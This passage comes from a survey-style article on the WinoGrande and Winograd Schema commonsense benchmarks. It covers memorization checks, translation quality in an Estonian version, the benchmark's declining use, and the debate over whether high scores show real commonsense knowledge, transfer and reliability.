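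Gevers and colleagues searched pretraining text for the development questions and also tested for memorization indirectly. They added Pythia and the first Llama to the models they tested because the pretraining text of both is public. For the indirect test, they rewrote two more sets of questions in the WinoWhat style: the WSC, which the models had certainly seen in part, and WinoGrande's test set, which they had probably not seen. If memorized sentences were raising the original scores, rewriting should lower scores most where a model had seen the originals. They concluded that memorization had a minimal effect on WinoGrande scores.

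That conclusion is convincing for the models examined, though the searches have gaps. Matching strings of words misses reworded questions. The searches also covered only the development questions, while the 40,000 training questions and their answers have been public since 2019. Training a model on them does not leak the test, but it does train the model on similar questions, so a score that looks zero-shot is closer to a fine-tuned one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish the training text of their main models, so outsiders cannot run the same search on the models with the highest scores.

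### Human and machine translation

Translated versions of WinoGrande test whether models can answer the same kind of question in other languages, but a translator can easily break a question. Ojastu and colleagues list twelve translation projects. Four used human translators, four used machine translation that people then corrected, and four used machine translation alone.

A translation student working with a professional translator produced an Estonian version of WinoGrande. Word-for-word translation often failed. In one question, someone prefers their own necklace to a friend's bracelet because one of the pieces "is cheap". The English word suggests poor quality, but the usual Estonian equivalent mostly means a low price, which could be a reason to prefer something. The translators therefore used a word that means "tacky".

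Grammar can also reveal the answer. In another question, a girl ate less beans than meat because the ____ "made her full". English uses "made" with both singular and plural nouns, but the Estonian verb form *tegi* goes only with a singular noun. Beans are plural, so a model could choose "meat" from the grammar alone. The translators changed the clause to say that she became full *from* the blank, which fits either answer.

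Estonian's 14 grammatical cases cause a different problem. A noun's ending depends on its role in the sentence, but the machine translator usually gave the candidates in their dictionary form, so often neither fit the blank. This is a little like asking an English speaker to complete "because of ____" with "he" or "they". The question becomes ungrammatical, but the error doesn't reveal the right answer.

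To compare machine translation with their own work, the researchers had GPT-4o translate the test set with a short, general instruction. After studying its mistakes, they gave GPT-4.1 detailed instructions on grammatical number, case and the overlap between twins, along with a list of Estonian names in every grammatical case. They then ran the same 12 models on all the versions.

| Models (average score) | English | Human translation | GPT-4o, short instructions | GPT-4.1, detailed instructions |
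|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five commercial models | 88.2% | 87.8% | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| Four larger open models | 80.3% | 74.8% | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| Three small open models | 55.7% | 55.7% | 54.8% | 54.0% |

The commercial models did almost as well in Estonian as in English, and both Gemini models did slightly better in Estonian. This comparison slightly favors Estonian, because the translators repaired the 89 faulty questions only in that version. On those questions, the larger open models scored 56.5% in English and 73.0% in Estonian. On the 1,617 questions that the translators neither repaired nor adapted to Estonian culture, the same models scored 81.3% in English and 74.7% in Estonian.

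Every model scored lower on machine translation than on human translation. If grammatical clues had been the main defect, the scores should have been higher. The human translator found that GPT-4o had changed the meaning of 246 of the 1,617 questions (15.2%) and GPT-4.1 had changed 191 (11.8%). In one question, Jessica's dog bites Christine's cat, but GPT-4.1's Estonian translation has the cat bite the dog, which makes it unclear who should be sorry.

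About three fifths of the loss came from questions whose meaning GPT-4o had preserved in translation. Compared with the human translation, the four larger open models scored 3.3 points lower on these questions and 11.8 points lower on those whose meaning had changed, but the first group was more than five times as large. Wrong case endings and unnatural phrasing are plausible causes of the loss where the meaning was preserved, but Ojastu and colleagues did not measure them.

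These results bear on larger multilingual tests that rely on machine translation, such as MuBench. GPT-4o translated the MuBench questions and graded its own translations. Han and colleagues kept 1,260 WinoGrande questions per language, almost certainly from the development set. GPT-4o averaged 71.7% on them across languages, 10.35 points below its English score. The best open model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, averaged 63.5%, 13.3 points below its English score.

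Some of that gap probably comes from the translations. The commercial models in the Estonian study scored about seven points lower on machine-translated Estonian than on English, and almost all of that loss disappeared with human translations. The MuBench checks covered meaning, natural language and cultural fit, but the paper describes no check that both candidates still fit the blank grammatically. But Estonian is only one language, and models may really be weaker in some of the 60 others.

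GPT-4o flagged 220 of about 80,000 translated WinoGrande questions as culturally sensitive, or 0.3%. The study of African languages that Ojastu and colleagues cite judged 20.6% of the questions culturally inappropriate. The languages and criteria differ, but such a wide gap suggests that GPT-4o missed many questions that people would have noticed.

### What researchers use the test for now

The companies with the strongest models had largely stopped reporting WinoGrande by 2025. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) listed 52 reasoning tests from official announcements and reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google up to August 2025. HellaSwag is the only commonsense test among them. Deveci and Ataman write that none of the three model families had used WinoGrande, but OpenAI reported GPT-4's score in 2023.

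They also found that once a company's models do well on a test, the company tends to stop using it for later models. They counted a test as solved when a model scored 80%, and 27 of the 52 tests had been solved. T5 reached that score on WinoGrande in 2020. The test is now of little use to a company comparing its best models, because about 5% of the questions are faulty and the top scores are already 90% or higher.

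Gevers and colleagues point out that WinoGrande was part of the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models that is now archived. The software that ran the leaderboard includes WinoGrande, so the test is easy to add to an experiment. In 2026, researchers were still using it to compare small models and training methods.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, compared ways of choosing web text for pretraining. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each, varying only the selection method, and averaged each model's accuracy on seven tests, including WinoGrande. The WinoGrande scores ranged from 50.8% to 53.0%. If the researchers used the 1,267 development questions, as is usual, random guessing would score between 47.2%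 and 52.8% about 95% of the time. For models this small, WinoGrande adds mostly noise to the average. It would be more informative for larger models, which score well above guessing.

WinoGrande is more useful for research on fine-tuning. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of fine-tuning a model so that its confidence matches how often it is right. It uses a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A test suits this purpose only if training makes a visible difference. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On WinoGrande, with the 640-question training set, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 76.0%.

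A model from the recent Qwen3 family got that starting score, which is no better than guessing. Its quick gain, like T5's, suggests that it already had most of the knowledge it needed.

Fine-tuning made the model more accurate but also badly overconfident. Samplawski and colleagues measured the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gives the correct answer. Lower is better, and always giving both candidates 50% would score 0.69. The model scored 1.66 before fine-tuning and 2.61 after it, even though it then answered three out of four questions correctly. If nearly all of the 2.61 comes from the questions it missed, the model typically gave the correct answer on those a probability of around 1 in 50,000.

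## What a score says about commonsense knowledge

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 94.7% of WinoGrande's test questions in 2025, slightly more than the crowd workers had. Whether it therefore has common sense depends on an argument with four steps:

1. The model answers these questions about as well as people do.
2. Answering them takes commonsense knowledge.
3. So the model has commonsense knowledge.
4. It can use that knowledge in other tasks.

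The WSC's designers committed to most of this argument before any program could satisfy its first step. Once programs could, researchers disputed different steps of it.

Sakaguchi and colleagues still thought a good score could be evidence of commonsense knowledge, but they suspected that models were answering the older questions correctly without using it, which led people to overestimate what machines knew. They proposed filtering the questions and continuing to replace them as models improved.

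Elazar and colleagues disputed the scores, attributing them to lax scoring, artifacts and knowledge that leaked in from large training sets. They still recommended using WinoGrande for testing, but not for training.

Both groups thought that better questions or better scoring could save the argument, but Kocijan and colleagues disagreed. They denied that answering the questions takes commonsense knowledge, and doubted that any collection of small instances of one simple task could test for it.

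### Pronouns as a stand-in for common sense

Kocijan and colleagues call the WSC a proxy problem, an easily marked task that stands in for an ability that is hard to measure directly. They now reject two claims about programs that pass it. The first, which seemed reasonable, is that a program must use the same facts as a human reader. Readers of Winograd's sentence about the permit, for example, presumably use the fact that fear of violence is a reason to refuse one. The second, which the designers hoped was true, is that a program that passes can act intelligently in general.

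In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, one of the challenge's designers, that it would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for solving it without any understanding. He liked Winograd's sentence but considered it one type of example among thousands. He expected a prize to attract engineers who would look for tricks for this narrow kind of problem, while the larger question of what it means to understand language remained daunting. Ed Hovy, another researcher, guessed that a smart graduate student could find a way to solve the challenge, and Vid Kocijan later got BERT to 72.5% on it as a graduate student.

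Hofstadter was right that models would pass the test without settling whether they have commonsense knowledge, but less right about how they would pass it. Nobody built BERT or GPT-3 to resolve pronouns, and the largest general-purpose models do well on Winograd-style questions with little or no training on them, so their success is hard to describe as a trick for one narrow task.

### The four lessons

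Kocijan and colleagues draw four lessons from the episode:

- Be cautious with proxy problems, because the gap between the proxy and the real target may be large.
- Do not assume that a machine does a task the way people do it.
- Make the test cover as much of the target ability as possible.
- Expect tension between tests that are easy to mark and tests that settle the question.

The lesson about methods weakens the argument most, because it means we can't infer commonsense knowledge from right answers. Bennett defends that inference in *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1*. He worked through the most famous schema and concluded that resolving this one example takes a rich inventory of concepts, detailed commonsense knowledge and special-purpose rules of inference. Results from a 2019 program that Kocijan and colleagues describe also support the inference. The program solved 84.2%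 of the 285 WSC sentences when people prepared the input and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software processed the sentences.

These results show what a program needs if it reasons explicitly, but they cannot show that every program needs it. A program could answer in another way, but that does not mean it did. Kocijan and colleagues say little about this other way except that large models learn linguistic patterns.

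Kocijan and colleagues point out that the WSC touches on physical, spatial and social reasoning but has only one schema about what people know of each other's beliefs, none about ethical choices and almost none about crafts or farming. WinoGrande's use of random WikiHow articles probably widened the range of topics. Its form is still narrow, because the answer is always one of two things that the text names. That excludes sentences like "I hiked for an hour and it tired me out", where "it" refers to the hiking, which no noun in the sentence names. They concede that a model that solves the existing schemas might well solve others on new topics.

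They suggest instead using tests that are harder to mark cleanly, such as having a program read a long document and answer open questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions.

Leora Morgenstern had taken a similar view of the scores in her 2021 commentary on WinoGrande. UNICORN had just reached 91.28%, and she expected models to match people soon, though not necessarily through real progress in commonsense reasoning. She expected the filter and the crowdsourcing techniques to outlast the dataset, the filter because other researchers could adapt it to remove artifacts more aggressively.

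Her forecast about the scores came true. Her conclusion, that solving WinoGrande does not indicate common sense, needs separate evidence that the models that solve it lack common sense. Kocijan and colleagues offered some evidence, now several years old, including nonsensical answers from language models and a story question from 1972 that GPT-3 got wrong.

### The case that the knowledge is real

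Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the case against the models. Elazar's group mostly studied systems trained on thousands of Winograd-style questions, and their analysis does not cover the later successes of models without such training. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the WSC after seeing at most a few dozen examples. Elazar and colleagues accepted that this fits their premise that common sense should come from somewhere other than the training questions. They added that GPT-3's pretraining text contained some of the WSC. That is a good reason to discount its WSC score, but a weaker reason to discount scores on WinoGrande, because WinoGrande's questions are much rarer online.

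Zero-shot results also weaken the case that artifacts explain the scores. An artifact such as the praise-and-blame pattern in the monkey question comes from the habits of one dataset's writers, and a model has to see many of their questions to learn how reliable it is. A model that has seen none of them can use only what it learned from ordinary text, which includes word associations, such as "anxiety" with "nerves", as well as whatever knowledge the text conveys.

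The line between association and knowledge is not obvious. A model that connects anxiety with bad nerves has learned something true about anxiety, even if it can do little with that information. Kocijan and colleagues admit that they cannot draw this line clearly for limits on what a word can describe.

The study of few-shot knowledge models supports the view that language models have real commonsense knowledge. It concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to express what it gained in pretraining. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) also supports this view, although it criticizes current models. It attributes their failures on simple everyday questions to not activating knowledge that they have.

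Much of the disagreement disappears once "has commonsense knowledge" is split into four claims: a model has a fact, can use it to fill in a blank, can use it in other tasks, and uses it reliably whenever it matters. High zero-shot scores on new questions are good evidence that a model has many everyday facts and can use them to fill in blanks. They are much weaker evidence for the claims about other tasks and reliability, where the critics' evidence is strongest.

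### Asking for the reason

One way to check whether a model has the relevant fact is to ask for it. In 2013, Charles Ortiz and other researchers suggested requiring programs to explain their answers. The designers left this out because they saw no clear way to mark explanations, and they suspect that marking them would have been a problem. Three later tests tried requiring explanations.

In *WinoWhy*, Zhang, Zhao and Song (2020) had five crowd workers give a reason for the right answer to each of the 273 WSC sentences. They mixed these with reasons people had given for the twin sentence and reasons GPT-2 had generated. For "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry", a person wrote that hungry things tend to eat, while GPT-2 generated the reason that "worm" is a common name for a variety of fish. Five workers then judged each reason, and the researchers kept the 1,270 that at least four accepted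 and the 1,595 that at most one accepted. A program that rejects every reason would score 55.67%.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande answered 87.55% of the WSC questions correctly but judged only 58.18% of the reasons for the answers correctly. That score on reasons was the best achieved without training on them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had taught the model to answer the questions rather than to understand the knowledge behind them.

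Their method makes that conclusion shaky. They joined each question and reason into one text and accepted the reason if the model gave the text a high enough probability. But a text's probability depends heavily on its length and choice of words, so a sound but clumsily worded reason can get a lower probability than a fluent bad one. They also picked the cutoff that worked best for each model, which probably explains why none fell below 55.67%.

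Models did better when they trained on the reasons, scoring up to 77.77%. Part of the improvement may come from recognizing GPT-2's style, since GPT-2 wrote a third of the original candidate reasons and most of those it wrote were poor.

He, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *WINOLOGIC*, objected to the reasons themselves. For the trophy sentence, WinoWhy counts as correct the reasons that the suitcase is too large, that "it is a game" and that the trophy does not fit. The first contradicts the answer, the second is irrelevant, and the third repeats the question. He and colleagues replaced crowd workers with logic. For "The father couldn't lift his son because he was too weak", two of their formulas are

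¬Poss(lift(Father, Son), S₀)

Poss(lift(x, y), s) ≡ Strong(x, s)

The first formula means that the father cannot lift his son in the starting situation S₀. The second is the commonsense rule that lifting is possible exactly when the lifter is strong. Putting the father in place of x gives ¬Strong(Father, S₀), so the father is the weak one. A theorem prover, a program that checks logical deductions, confirmed that the formulas lead to the right answer.

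The prover checks whether the answer follows from the rule, but not whether the rule is true. The rule is false if taken literally, because a strong person still cannot lift a truck. The two formulas also don't determine whether the son is weak. Readers choose the father because his weakness explains the failure, which fits Bennett's view that people prefer the reading that makes a text coherent.

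He and colleagues turned each rule into an English sentence and wrote a false version of it. In one false version, for example, a person cannot lift another because he is "way too strong". Six students checked the sentences, and the researchers dropped those on which more than one student disagreed with the label, leaving 518. Always answering "false" scores 51.9%. The best model, again RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande, scored between 55.8% and 57.1%, depending on how the sentences referred to the people and objects. Random guessing on 518 sentences scores between 45.7% and 54.3% in 95% of cases, so the model did only slightly better than chance.

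The researchers compared a text stating the right answer followed by the rule with a text stating the wrong answer followed by the same rule. If the model preferred the text with the right answer, it counted as accepting the rule. A model that always preferred the right answer, whatever the rule, would count as accepting every rule, including the false ones, and score 48%.

In one of the three wordings, the 14 models preferred the right answer for 52% of the true rules and 49% of the false ones on average. The same kinds of model averaged about 65% on the WSC in Zhang's study. So they mostly stopped being able to answer the question once it took the form "he is more likely to refer to the man than the son because". The low scores show that these models could not use their knowledge in an unfamiliar format, but they are weaker evidence that the models lacked the knowledge.

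Only one of the three tests used WinoGrande, and it was small. Yordanov, Kocijan and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Out-of-Domain Transfer Learning of Natural Language Explanations*, wrote explanations for 250 WinoGrande questions and trained a small T5 to give both an answer and a reason. Crowd workers rated the reasons that came with correct answers, from 0 for "No" to 100 for "Yes". The version with the best reasons averaged 44.1 and answered 56% of 100 test questions correctly, which is within the range expected from guessing. The version with the most correct answers, 60.2%, averaged 8.7 for its reasons. Many of the acceptable reasons only repeated the question with the blank filled in. Because the model could hardly answer the questions, these results provide little evidence about whether more accurate models know why their answers are right.

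All these results come from models released by 2020, and nobody seems to have published scores for newer ones. Current models can produce reasons, as GPT-4o-mini did when Gevers and colleagues sorted WinoGrande's questions by type.

The newer difficulty is that a good reason may have nothing to do with how the model chose its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes explanations that sound right to people from explanations that reflect what the model did, and warns that people may rely too much on the first kind. A plausible reason is therefore good evidence that a model has learned a fact, but poor evidence that it used the fact to choose its answer.

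### Using the knowledge in other tasks

If an object does not fit into a container, it will not fit into a smaller container. Kocijan and colleagues point out that this holds whether someone is working out what a pronoun refers to, following a film in which a character packs a bag, or programming a robot to load boxes. They suspect that a fine-tuned model may be able to use such a fact only for working out pronouns.

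Translation is a direct check because some languages force the translator to work out what "it" means. In "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made", "it" becomes *sie* in German if it means the shovel and *er* if it means the rake. According to Kocijan and colleagues, Emelin and Sennrich built a translation test from WinoGrande questions about objects in 2021 and found that existing systems resolved the pronouns poorly. This shows that the translation systems of the time had or used little commonsense knowledge. It would be evidence that such knowledge fails to transfer only if the same systems could have answered the original questions.

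Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested transfer on a larger scale. They ran 23 open models from 2024 or earlier on WinoGrande and three other commonsense tests, on reworked versions of all four, and on eight tasks that need unstated everyday knowledge, such as detecting sarcasm or tracking what a character wrongly believes. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so a plain correlation would be weak evidence of transfer. To account for this, they added tests of grammar, mathematics and science as controls. They fitted a formula to five families of models, used it to predict the sixth family's task scores from model size and control scores, and checked whether adding the commonsense scores improved the prediction.

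Results improved consistently on two tasks, one about false beliefs and one about whether a story is physically possible. They also improved on a third, about what a sentence takes for granted. On three others, the gain depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. Sarcasm and a second test of social understanding remained hard to predict. Gevers and Daelemans concluded that commonsense tests give evidence about particular tasks, not about common sense in general.

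The original four tests also ranked the models in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of about 0.92, although one is supposed to be about social life and another about physical objects. One would expect this if the tests mostly measure how good a model is overall. The ranking on WinoWhat, the rewritten WinoGrande, was less similar to the others.

Some of the failed predictions may be noise. The second test of social understanding has only 31 questions, so a model's score on it can easily be off by nine points either way. Noise is a less likely explanation for the failure on sarcasm, which has about 100 questions, because the story task is no larger and was among the easiest to predict.

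The doubts about transfer extend beyond Winograd-style questions. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a reexamination of HellaSwag in which models often chose the same ending even when the researchers replaced the start of the story with irrelevant text.

### Using it reliably

For a household robot or a self-driving car, whether the model uses a fact every time matters more than whether it has the fact. BrainBench tests this with 100 questions that are meant to be trivial for people. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 meters away to get a boat repaired. Another asks whether to google troubleshooting steps or call the provider when the internet is down.

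In March 2026 the best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, answered 80.3% of questions correctly. GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Average accuracy was lowest, at 40%, on questions like the one about the boat, in which an object has to be brought along, and on questions about what someone can see from a certain position.

Tang also counted the questions a model got right on every run. The best model did this on 74.0% of questions, and Tang took the gap between that figure and its 80.3% average as a sign that its reasoning was partly random. The paper reports ten runs, but it also reports 300 responses to 100 questions, and its percentages fit three runs. Over three runs, the model gave at least one wrong answer on 26 questions, and about three quarters of its answers to those questions were wrong. If it had had an 80.3% chance of answering each question correctly on each run, it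 would have got only about 52% of questions right all three times. Its mistakes were therefore mostly repeated errors on particular questions. This fits Tang's own explanation that the model follows a rule that usually works, such as walking when a place is close, and misses the detail that makes the rule wrong.

The score does not show how often models fail in daily use. Tang drew some of the question types from collections of known AI failures, so the test measures whether models still make mistakes people have already noticed. It has no formal human baseline. In the paired car-wash study, human raters made some mistakes, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched their score. The rise from GPT-4o's 39.7% to GPT-5.4's 70.7% suggests that many of these failures go away as models improve.

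Extra reasoning raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about three points. It helped on questions about what people mean and hurt on some other types, but each type has just five questions, so a few answers account for the differences.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found a more specific weakness in models trained to reason at length. They are nearly perfect when everyday inference agrees with textbook logic but much worse when the two differ. For example, a child who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" concludes that not mowing means no money. That conclusion does not follow logically, but a person who failed to draw it would seem to lack common sense.
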